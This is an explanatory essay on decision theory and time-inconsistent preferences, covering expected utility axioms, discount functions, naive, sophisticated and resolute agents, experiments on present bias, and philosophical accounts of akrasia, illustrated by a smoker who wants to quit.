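# Can a rational decision system resolve people's conflicting and time-inconsistent desires?

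## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. Its standard model, which mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed during the twentieth century, describes an agent that ranks possible outcomes consistently, judges how likely each act is to bring them about, and picks the act that does best on average. People don't closely fit this model, because they want incompatible things, drop plans they made in earnest, and come to care about different things as they age. Can the model still represent such a person, and could a system built on it choose well for them?

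### One smoker, four explanations

A woman who wants to give up smoking resolves on Sunday night to stop. On Monday she buys a packet on the way to work, smokes half of it, and regrets it by evening. Her situation is common. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, 53.3% tried, and 8.8% succeeded. In a 2014 national survey analysed in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017), 71.5% of smokers regretted ever having started.

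In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn about this using the example of a smoker like her. A model fitted to her purchases might predict her next purchase very well and still be wrong about what she values, because several quite different explanations fit the same purchases.

As she stands at the kiosk, she may sincerely want both the cigarette and healthy lungs. In that case she has made no error and has not changed her mind, but whatever she does, she will give up something she cares about.

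Or her ranking may depend on how far off the cigarette is. On Sunday she ranks a smoke-free Monday above a Monday with cigarettes, but when Monday comes she reverses that ranking without having learnt anything new. This reversal is called time inconsistency. It would also explain the regret, since the Sunday ranking returns once the temptation has passed.

Her values may also have changed for good. Perhaps at twenty she cared about the company of other smokers and hardly at all about being sixty, while at forty she cares about her children and wishes she had never started smoking. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives a clearer example. For years Blandine wanted to play in a band and explore the emotional side of life through music, but she has lost that desire entirely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university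 offers her a place. Her ranking of the two options has changed because she values different things, not because a temptation is near, and there is no reason to expect her old values to return.

Finally, the smoker may be mistaken about the facts. If she believes that a few cigarettes a day do no harm, her desires may be consistent while her information is wrong. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The wasted walk is still good evidence that this person likes noodles.

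These explanations call for different help. Telling the smoker the truth about her lungs corrects a mistake, but it doesn't help if her desires conflict, because then she already knows the truth. If her ranking flips at the kiosk, locking up the packet until evening may be just what she needs. If her values have really changed, the lock enforces wishes she no longer holds. Actual smokers probably combine several of these and are also chemically dependent, so the example is only a rough guide. The smoker may also judge, even as she buys the packet, that she ought not to. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

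### Preferences and utilities

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above, below or equal to another. A smoker prefers quitting to smoking if she ranks quitting higher. Theorists disagree about what this ranking consists in. Many economists have favoured "revealed preference theory", which identifies a person's preferences with her choices or her dispositions to choose. On this view, if the smoker bought cigarettes, she preferred them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable, which explains the choice but can differ from it. Her behaviour is then evidence of her preferences but doesn't settle what they are, so it becomes an open question whether she chose what she preferred.

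A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Someone who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Utilities of 900, 2 and 1 would represent the same order.

Numbers that only rank outcomes can't reliably be averaged to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers give only the order, we can relabel the 5 as 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes the second gamble look better.

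The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure the distances between desires as well as their order. Suppose the traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she has no preference between the two options. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, then Bangkok is 0.75, and if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. The starting point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature. Pettigrew makes this comparison to show which statements are meaningful. It makes sense to say that one gap between outcomes is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is four times as good as another. Calling Bristol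 twice as hot as Irkutsk is meaningless for the same reason, since the ratio would change in Fahrenheit.

Expected utility is the average of the utilities an act might bring, weighted by their probabilities. Pettigrew's example is a learner driver deciding whether to practise before a test. Suppose passing has a utility of 10 for her, failing has a utility of 0, and practising subtracts 1 whether she passes or fails. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of passing with practice and 50% without, practising has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7 and not practising has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should practise.

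### Choices that unfold in steps

Many choices come in a series, and computer scientists describe these in slightly different terms. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. A reward function scores each step an agent takes. Buying a membership scores −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards +30, and going home 0. A policy says what the agent does in each situation, for example "buy a membership when you have none, and exercise once you have one". A discount function weights each reward by how far off it is. In the gym example, a reward *t* steps away has weight 1/(1 + *t*), so the next step counts for a half and the one after that for a third. The agent prefers the course of action with the higher discounted total, just as the traveller preferred the option with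 the higher utility.

Work out the totals and something odd happens. Before buying, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy comes to −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats going home at 0. So the agent buys. Now the exercise is immediate and the benefit one step away, and the plan comes to −16 + 15 = −1. Going home is better. The reward function is the same throughout and the agent has learnt nothing, yet its preference has reversed, much as the smoker's did between Sunday and Monday. (Not every discount function has this effect.)

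### The four axioms

All of this presupposes that a person's preferences can be turned into utilities in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out in 1944 exactly when they can. They considered an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities, where a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. Their conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, come to this:

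- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other. It never shrugs and says that the two cannot be compared.
- *Transitivity.* If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery offering B with some probability, and C otherwise, is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B.

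Each condition is disputed. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent worse off for certain. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C can trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A, which leaves her with what she started with and less money. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people think this is false when they first hear it, though most of them would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Completeness is much more doubtful, particularly for someone torn between goods as different as pleasure and health.

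Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The construction extends the holiday example. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Every prize in a complicated lottery can then be replaced with its matching gamble, and by independence the lottery keeps its place in the ranking. If the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery it amounts to, the result is a single gamble between the best and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble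 equals the original lottery's expected utility, and a consistent agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to people who meet its conditions, and experiments can test whether real people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* notes that much of the empirical work on expected utility tests axioms like these. People often violate them, and the best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose first between lotteries 1 and 2, then between lotteries 3 and 4. The prizes are in dollars.

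| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Lottery 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people choose lottery 2, because they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had 2,400 dollars for sure, and then lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing anyway and may as well go for the bigger prize. But within each pair the last column is the same whichever lottery you choose, so by independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, the two choices are identical. No utility function over these dollar prizes can produce both answers. Many people who give both answers are not embarrassed by this, which also casts doubt on the claim that reason requires independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*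 (2022) treats it as long established that people typically do not conform to expected utility theory, and the current dispute is over whether they should.

The utilities summarise a ranking, whatever its grounds, so they do not measure welfare either. A woman who ranks giving a kidney to a stranger above keeping it has a higher utility for giving it, even if she will be sicker and poorer afterwards. Some theorists hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, and others regard it as a convenient way to record the ranking. The mathematics is compatible with both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises this point about a later theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The derived functions need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, although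 a match may well be the best explanation of why the preferences fit the functions so neatly.

So we cannot simply add two people's utilities. You and I might rank the three holidays identically, down to the 3/4 chance, even if I would love to go to Cardiff and you only find it the least bad of the three. The same problem may arise if we add the smoker's utilities at twenty to his or her utilities at forty.

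The theorem also concerns a ranking held at one moment. An agent could satisfy all four axioms on Sunday and again on Monday with the opposite ranking. So even perfect consistency at each moment would not rule out the reversal at the kiosk.

### Describing, advising, deciding

What would it mean to "resolve" desires like the smoker's? Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to "explain, predict, and prescribe" choices. It is easy to move from explaining and predicting choices to prescribing them without noticing.

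A system resolves her desires in a descriptive sense if it accounts for what she does. A shop deciding how many packets to stock needs nothing more. Skalse and Abate make this distinction for machine learning, saying that an inferred reward function must match someone's real preferences if the aim is to find out what she wants, but that the match matters little if the aim is to imitate her.

Advising her is harder, because an adviser has to work out which of her desires should count and by how much, and then recommend something she could recognise as serving her own ends. She is free to ignore the advice, but she loses that freedom if the system decides for her, for example by refusing to sell her the packet on Monday because of what she asked for on Sunday. Deciding for her requires a justification for acting on one of her rankings rather than the other while she objects, and a model of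 her behaviour, however accurate, does not provide one.

The question divides into three. The first is whether a utility function can represent someone whose desires conflict, reverse and change, or whether it would leave out something that matters to her. The second is whether a system can choose well for her, whether or not a utility function can represent her. The system must first settle whether to follow her present wishes, her later ones, or those she would have if she were better informed. The third is how to choose when the consequences are too hard to foresee, a problem even for someone with perfectly orderly desires. Calculating expected utility requires a probability for each outcome, but the effects of any act, including quitting smoking, run on through other people's lives far beyond what anyone can foresee. Philosophers call the resulting predicament cluelessness, which means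 having no idea which of two acts has the better consequences overall. If that is our situation, even an ideal reasoner might have no grounds for choosing one act over another.

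## Why plans made today are abandoned tomorrow

Most people value a distant benefit less than a near one, and that alone doesn't make them inconsistent. A smoker who hardly cares about her health at sixty may hold that view every day of her life. Whether she abandons her plans depends on the shape of her discount function, which describes how the value she places on a benefit falls as the delay grows. Economists and psychologists mainly work with three shapes.

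### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting multiplies a benefit's weight by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a benefit *t* steps away has weight γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting gives the same benefit a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), with a larger *k* for a more impatient person. The gym example used hyperbolic discounting with *k* = 1.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called the beta-delta model, gives a reward available now a weight of 1 and a reward t periods away a weight of βδᵗ, where δ plays the same role as γ in the exponential function. A β below 1 reduces the weight of all future rewards by the same proportion, and the extra weight this leaves on the present is called present bias. When β = 1, there is no present bias and the function is exponential. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019)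 describes this as the most widely used model of present bias, since it allows for reversals and is still fairly easy to calculate with.

| Discount function | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Fall at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 37%, 10%, 10% |

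For a hyperbolic discounter, one more day of waiting lowers a reward's value a lot if the wait starts now and very little if it starts next month. In the standard example, given by Evans and colleagues, someone discounts a reward *t* days away by a factor of 1/(1 + *t*). They take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts for only $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person waits for the larger sum, since 110/32 is a little more than 100/31. On day 30 they switch to the $100, which is now available immediately. The example sets *k* to 1 in the general formula 1/(1 + *kt*). That is far too steep for real people choosing between sums of money, but any *k* above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

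### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1956) asked when a person will stick to a plan. He imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period, picks the best schedule today, and can reconsider at any time. The consumer's tastes and means turn out as expected. Strotz proved that if the consumer weights each date by its distance from the present, only exponential discounting guarantees that the consumer will keep to the original schedule.

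Suppose a person gives weight *d*(*n*) to something *n* days away, with *d*(0) = 1. On Wednesday, Friday is two days away and Saturday is three, so she weights Saturday *d*(3)/*d*(2) times as much as Friday. On Thursday the ratio is *d*(2)/*d*(1), and on Friday it is *d*(1)/*d*(0), though only today's date has changed. If she is never to change her mind about how to divide things between the two days, these ratios must all equal the same number, γ. Then *d*(1) is γ, *d*(2) is γ², and so on, which makes *d* an exponential function.

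If the ratios differ, we can construct a choice that reverses as time passes. Under the hyperbolic function in the table, Saturday counts for two thirds as much as Friday when today is Thursday, but only half as much once Friday arrives. If the Saturday benefit is between 1.5 and 2 times as large as the Friday one, a person will plan on Thursday to wait for it, then take the smaller benefit when Friday comes. An exponential discounter doesn't reverse her plans this way, because all the future weights grow by the same factor as the days pass, so the plans keep the same ranking.

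Consistency in this sense has little to do with prudence. Someone with γ = 0.1 per day barely cares about next week, but this discounting will never make them regret a plan. The theorem covers only weight that depends on how far away a date is, and favouring a date can reverse plans only if it involves weight of that kind. In Strotz's example, a man looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, he gives it the same weight in June as in August, so no reversal follows.

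### Three agents at the gym

In the gym example, with its costs of 1 and 16 and its later benefit of 30, the hyperbolic discounter values the options like this at the two points of choice:

| | Before buying | At the gym door |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | no longer possible |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefit | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |

Exponential discounters with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 would each make the same decision about exercising beforehand and at the door. The agent with γ = 0.5 also gives the next step half weight, and at the door would also value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1. One step earlier, it gives the benefit a weight of a quarter instead of a third, so it values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 and goes straight home. The more patient agent, with γ = 0.9, values the plan at 8.9 beforehand and at 11 at the door, so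 it buys the membership and uses it.

For the hyperbolic discounter they don't agree, and what happens depends on how the agent handles the disagreement. Skalse and Abate define three types:

- A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that it will follow it. It buys the membership, reaches the door, works out the best plan afresh, and goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices correctly and does the best it can given those predictions. It foresees that it would turn back at the door, sees that a membership would therefore be a waste of 1, and never buys one.
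- A *resolute* agent keeps to the ranking it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises, even though at the door it would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the three definitions pick out exactly the same policies, which are the ones computer scientists ordinarily call optimal. Under any other discount function, the definitions can pick out different policies, as they do here, so "the optimal policy" no longer has a single meaning.

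A resolute agent needs to keep track of time because it may have to behave differently in the same situation depending on how long ago it started, while a naive or sophisticated agent can decide from its current situation alone. Skalse and Abate show that a sophisticated agent may have two policies available with different values, each a best response to a correct forecast of its own behavior. Mixing the two evenly can produce a policy that isn't sophisticated.

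The naive agent does badly by any standard, since it pays for a membership and gets nothing, and it would have preferred going straight home both before and after. There is no neutral way to say which of the other two does better. The resolute agent scores 1 and the sophisticated agent 0 by the first ranking, but by the ranking at the door, the resolute agent is about to make itself worse off for a preference it no longer has. Strotz thought this was a mistake. He held that it isn't rational to obey an old plan merely because it was once the best one, though he added that a rational person will foresee such conflicts and allow for them.

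Strotz described two ways of allowing for them. Someone who practises "consistent planning" rejects any plan that she won't carry out and chooses the best of the rest, as the sophisticated agent does. Someone who precommits removes the later option or attaches a penalty to it, and so gets the resolute agent's result without needing the same willpower. Strotz had his own university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. He asked why people don't precommit more often, and his answer was uncertainty. People who don't know what they will want or be able to afford next year will also give something up to keep their options open.

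Foresight is more useful when people can avoid the temptation. Evans and colleagues describe two walkers, Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest path to the café, passes the doughnut shop and goes in. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, and she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Without a longer route, Beth might expect to give in and just go to a nearer doughnut shop straight away, unless she wanted the café enough to be sure she would walk past the one on the way.

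### How strong is present bias?

Strotz relied on everyday observation. He pointed out that people resolve to start saving next month, and that the US Army attracted recruits by offering them leave from the day they enlisted. Later researchers ran experiments. In the classic design, people choose in advance and can later choose again.

In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for delivery a week later. When the day came, they gave everyone a surprise chance to switch. According to Strack and Taubinsky's *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (2021), about 50% chose the healthy snack in advance and about 20% on the day, and switches to the unhealthy snack were far more common than switches away from it.

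Economists have also studied real gym members, notably DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006). Strack and Taubinsky cite that work among studies that try to estimate both how inconsistent people are and how aware they are of it. These studies typically find that people are only partly aware. If so, most people are somewhere between the naive and the sophisticated agent, and buy some memberships they will hardly use while turning down others.

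Many economists estimate β with the convex time budget. Participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for later earns interest. The experimenter varies the dates and the interest rate over about twenty questions, which makes it possible to estimate β, δ and the curvature of the utility function together. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger ran such experiments with both money and tedious tasks. Participants assigned about half of the work to the earlier date when they decided in advance, but about 45% when they decided on that date. Their decisions about money showed no such shift overall.

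Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. About 77% of the estimates were below 1, the direction of present bias. The averages below exclude three estimates that had an outsized effect on the results.

| Reward | Number of estimates | Average weighted by precision | Average allowing for differences between studies | After correcting for selective reporting (three methods) |
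|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 217 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Money | 193 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Effort | 24 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

Imai and colleagues corrected their estimates because researchers who expect to find present bias may be slower to publish results without it. They found modest signs of this, which were stronger in the experiments on effort. They conclude that β is close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. However, one of their three correction methods raises the effort figure to 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. Only 24 of the 220 estimates, from nine studies, are for effort, so the evidence on effort is much thinner than the total suggests.

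The low figure for money may be a poor measure of present bias. A discount function applies to what people experience at a given time, and someone who receives $20 today needn't spend it today. Experimenters also often delay the earliest payment slightly so that it is no easier to collect than the later one. *How Soon is Now?*, a paper on a laboratory experiment in Kenya, raises the possibility that these delays hide the bias. Some evidence in the meta-analysis is consistent with this. Estimates of β were lower when participants had the "immediate" money in hand by the end of the session than when it came later that day. Imai and colleagues also mention an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias.

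If β is 0.9 and, for simplicity, δ is 1, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to the agent at the gym door, so it goes in. It would turn back only if β were below about 0.53. With β at 0.9 and the effort of exercising still counted as −16, an agent that already had a membership would plan to exercise and then fail to do so only if the benefit were between 16 and about 17.8. So a bias of the size measured in these experiments reverses a plan only when the benefit is slightly larger than the effort. The smoker's temptation may still be strong, because an average can hide large differences between people, and dull laboratory tasks are a poor guide to the pull of nicotine.

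### When a reversal is not inconsistency

Someone who plans a picnic but stays at home because it rains has changed her plan without being inconsistent. The experiments are evidence of inconsistency only if nothing relevant changed between the first choice and the second, and two lines of criticism suggest that quite a lot may have changed.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties that researchers had tended to conflate. Suppose that in week 0 you prefer $105 in week 5 to $100 in week 4.

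- *Stationarity* means that in week 0 you would also take $105 in week 1 over $100 now. At any one moment, only the gap between the two dates matters.
- *Time invariance* means that you would give the same answer about "now or in a week" whether someone asked you in week 0 or in week 4.
- *Time consistency* means that when week 4 comes, you still prefer to wait until week 5 for the $105.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Many experimenters test only stationarity, by asking all their questions on one day, and infer inconsistency if it fails. That inference is valid only if time invariance holds. Strotz assumed it does in his model, where the same discount function moves forward with the calendar. But time invariance may fail in practice, for example when a student is short of cash in week 4 but not in week 0.

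Halevy therefore measured all three. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at an earlier date and sums from $99 to $110 a week later, which showed how much extra each student wanted for waiting. In week 0 they chose between payment now and in week 1, and between payment in week 4 and in week 5. In week 4 they chose again between payment now and in week 5. Because the students met for class every week anyway, collecting a later payment took no extra effort. On average, they wanted $104.21 in week 5 instead of $100 in week 4 when they decided in week 0, and $104.92 when they decided in week 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

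Individual students' answers varied much more than the averages. Of 117 students, 56 gave exactly the same answer both times, and 70 gave answers within a dollar of each other. Of the 61 whose answers changed, 25 had satisfied stationarity in week 0, so a one-day experiment would have missed their inconsistency. Another 15 students were consistent but violated stationarity, so a one-day experiment would have wrongly counted them as people who abandon plans. They may, for example, have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay. Only 37 of the 61 changed in the direction of present bias, which isn't reliably more than half. Of those 37, 18 belonged to a small group who always took the immediate $100 in at least one session, and Halevy suggests that they simply needed the money. A second version of the experiment with 59 students gave similar results.

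Halevy also doubts the contrast that Augenblick and his co-authors drew between effort and money. Their participants made the advance decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. Chance also helped determine which decision would count, and people are known to respond to such risks in ways unrelated to impatience.

Strack and Taubinsky's criticism goes further and applies even to carefully run experiments in which people choose twice. They show that consistent people could have produced the snack results. Suppose that on any given day there is a 20% chance that you will feel gorged and badly want something healthy, so that the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less to you than the healthy one. On other days it is worth 1 more. If you don't know a week ahead how you will feel, the unhealthy snack has an expected advantage of 0.8 × 1 +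 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so you order the healthy one. Now suppose that 38% of people don't know a week ahead how they will feel and 62% do. In advance, everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second choose healthy snacks, about 50% in all. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged choose one, and everyone who switches does so towards the unhealthy snack.

The same problem affects the estimates of β. Strack and Taubinsky take an imaginary data set, similar to the real one on effort, in which people allocate 50% of the work to the earlier date when they decide in advance and an average of 45% when that date arrives. They then vary the assumptions about what people learn between the two decisions. The usual assumptions give a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly the work becomes more tiresome. Other assumptions that fit the data exactly as well give values from 0.15 to 8.17, and a β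 of 8.17 would mean an enormous bias towards the future.

Strack and Taubinsky also prove a general result about choices along a single scale, such as the share of work to do first, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. An observer who sees only how people rank the options can rule out consistency only if the ranking of some pair always reverses when the time comes, whatever the circumstances that day. If a person plans to do half the work first but sometimes does more than half, the observer can't rule out that the person is consistent and their circumstances fluctuate. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type in which the ranking of a pair always reverses.

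None of this shows that people are consistent. Explaining the snack choices without present bias requires a rare craving for healthy food that is five times as strong as the common craving for unhealthy food. A similar imbalance would have to exist wherever people drift towards immediate pleasures. Many readers will find present bias the more natural explanation, but the choices alone don't establish it, let alone its size.

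### Designs that can tell the difference

The weakness of the snack experiment is that it records which snack people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. An experimenter can fix this by asking participants to price the snacks in something whose value to them stays the same between the two decisions, such as money paid on a distant date. In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that inconsistency can be identified when preferences can be "priced out" in this way.

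Strack and Taubinsky's snack example shows why the method works. Suppose one unit of utility is worth one dollar of distant money. In advance, an uncertain but consistent person would pay 20 cents to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $5 for it one time in five, and the other four times she would want $1 to accept it. Her average price on the day is still 20 cents in favour of the healthy snack, because the average reflects the full strength of her rare craving for it. A present-biased person's average price would shift towards the unhealthy snack. Strack and Taubinsky consider the necessary conditions plausible in some recent experiments on work, including those by Augenblick and Rabin and by Fedyk.

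Having people choose twice can also be informative if very little can change unexpectedly between the two dates, because a reversal then has few explanations other than time inconsistency. Such conditions are hard to arrange in practice. Strack and Taubinsky find that stable differences between people account for only a small part of the variation in how they revise their choices, which suggests that much of it comes from passing moods and new information.

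Another approach is to study plans that already specify how to respond to new information. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues used brokerage records and experiments to compare people's plans for taking risks with what they did. People typically planned to continue after gains and stop after losses. Instead, they cashed in their gains early and kept gambling after losses. A loss is new information, but these people had already decided what to do if they lost, so the loss by itself doesn't explain the change. Delay doesn't obviously explain it either, which suggests that some plans fail for reasons no discount function would capture.

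## Acting against one's own better judgement

The naive agent at the gym door acts on the ranking it has by then. Akrasia is harder to understand because the action conflicts with even the agent's current ranking. An akratic smoker lights up while judging that she would do better not to. If this really happens, a system can't infer what she wants from her actions alone.

### Why akrasia looks impossible

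In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached the same conclusion for a different reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains. Hare thought that "I ought to stop" answers the question "What shall I do?", and that accepting the answer sincerely means acting on it if one can. On this view, a smoker who says she ought to stop but buys another packet either can't help herself, like Medea overcome by fury, or doesn't really judge that she ought to stop and is only repeating what other people would say.

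Some people do fit these descriptions, but an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin seems to fit neither. Austin, who is very partial to ice cream, takes two portions at a college dinner where there is only one for each person. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or gobble, and people often give in to temptation in this calm way.

Donald Davidson gave the puzzle its modern form in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). He counts an action as akratic if the agent does it intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. He then sets out three principles, each of which he finds self-evident:

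- *Wanting leads to doing.* If someone wants to do A more than B and believes she is free to do either, she will do A if she does either of them intentionally.
- *Judging leads to wanting.* If she judges that it would be better to do A than B, she wants to do A more than B.
- *Akrasia happens.* People sometimes do perform akratic actions.

If people most want to do what they judge best, and do what they most want, then a smoker who judges it better to abstain will abstain, unless she smokes by accident or believes she has no choice. Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, therefore seems impossible.

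### Davidson's solution

Davidson argued that the three principles are compatible, and that they seem to clash because we misunderstand how reasons support conclusions. He compared practical reasoning to forecasting the weather. A falling barometer is strong evidence of rain, and a red sky at night is strong evidence against it. If each sign alone justified its conclusion, then on an evening with both we would have to conclude that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. It is more sensible to treat each sign as support for a forecast, which still leaves us to decide what to expect.

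Reasons for acting work in the same way. "Given the harm to my lungs, abstaining is better" doesn't contradict "given the pleasure, smoking is better". The smoker can weigh everything she thinks relevant and conclude that, given all of it, abstaining is better. This all-things-considered judgement is still conditional, because it is only about what her reasons support. An unconditional judgement is simply that one act is better than the other, without any "given".

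According to Davidson, only unconditional judgements lead directly to wanting and doing. The akratic smoker sees that her reasons as a whole favour abstaining, but she doesn't go on to judge unconditionally that abstaining is better. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that she can end up smoking because her unconditional judgement follows from only some of her reasons, such as the pleasure.

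So she doesn't contradict herself, but Davidson still thinks she is irrational. She violates his principle of continence, that people should do whatever all their available reasons favour on balance. She has a reason to smoke, but no reason to act on it instead of her better reasons to abstain. Davidson concludes that akratic people can't fully make sense of their own behaviour.

The main objection to Davidson is that some people seem to conclude outright that one action is best and still act against that conclusion. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he could have thought it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has only judged what his reasons support and hasn't concluded that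 abstaining is best, but nothing in the story suggests this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers on the subject think Davidson failed to show how weakness of will is possible.

One response is to give up the principle that judging leads to wanting, as *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) recommends. Alfred Mele, for example, holds that a person can desire something more or less strongly than they value it, particularly when the reward is close. This easily explains Sam's case, but it makes a free choice harder to distinguish from a compulsion, because a desire that moves Sam against everything he thinks may be compelling him. The link between judgement and action also can't be too weak. Hare pointed out that without any link, acting against one's judgement would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another.

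It seems more plausible that judging something better usually, but not always, makes a person want it more. Under this weaker principle, Sam's case is possible but still puzzling, and his behaviour on most days would remain good evidence of what he thinks best.

### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is the unreasonable abandonment of a resolution, which is an intention formed to hold out against expected temptations. He thought philosophers had instead been discussing akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. A smoker who judges that she should quit but has never planned to is akratic every time she lights up, but on Holton's account she isn't weak-willed, because she has no resolution to break. Another smoker resolves to quit, feels the craving she expected, and persuades herself that this month is a bad time to do it. She is weak-willed but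 not akratic, since smoking no longer goes against her judgement.

Holton also claimed that this is what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", and Mele tested the claim on students. When he asked them to define the term, about 15% mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't do, and only about 1% mentioned doing something one had decided not to do. He also told students about Joe, who thinks it best to quit smoking at New Year but never decides to. 80% agreed that Joe displayed some weakness of will, but only 58% disagreed when the statement was that he did *not* display any.

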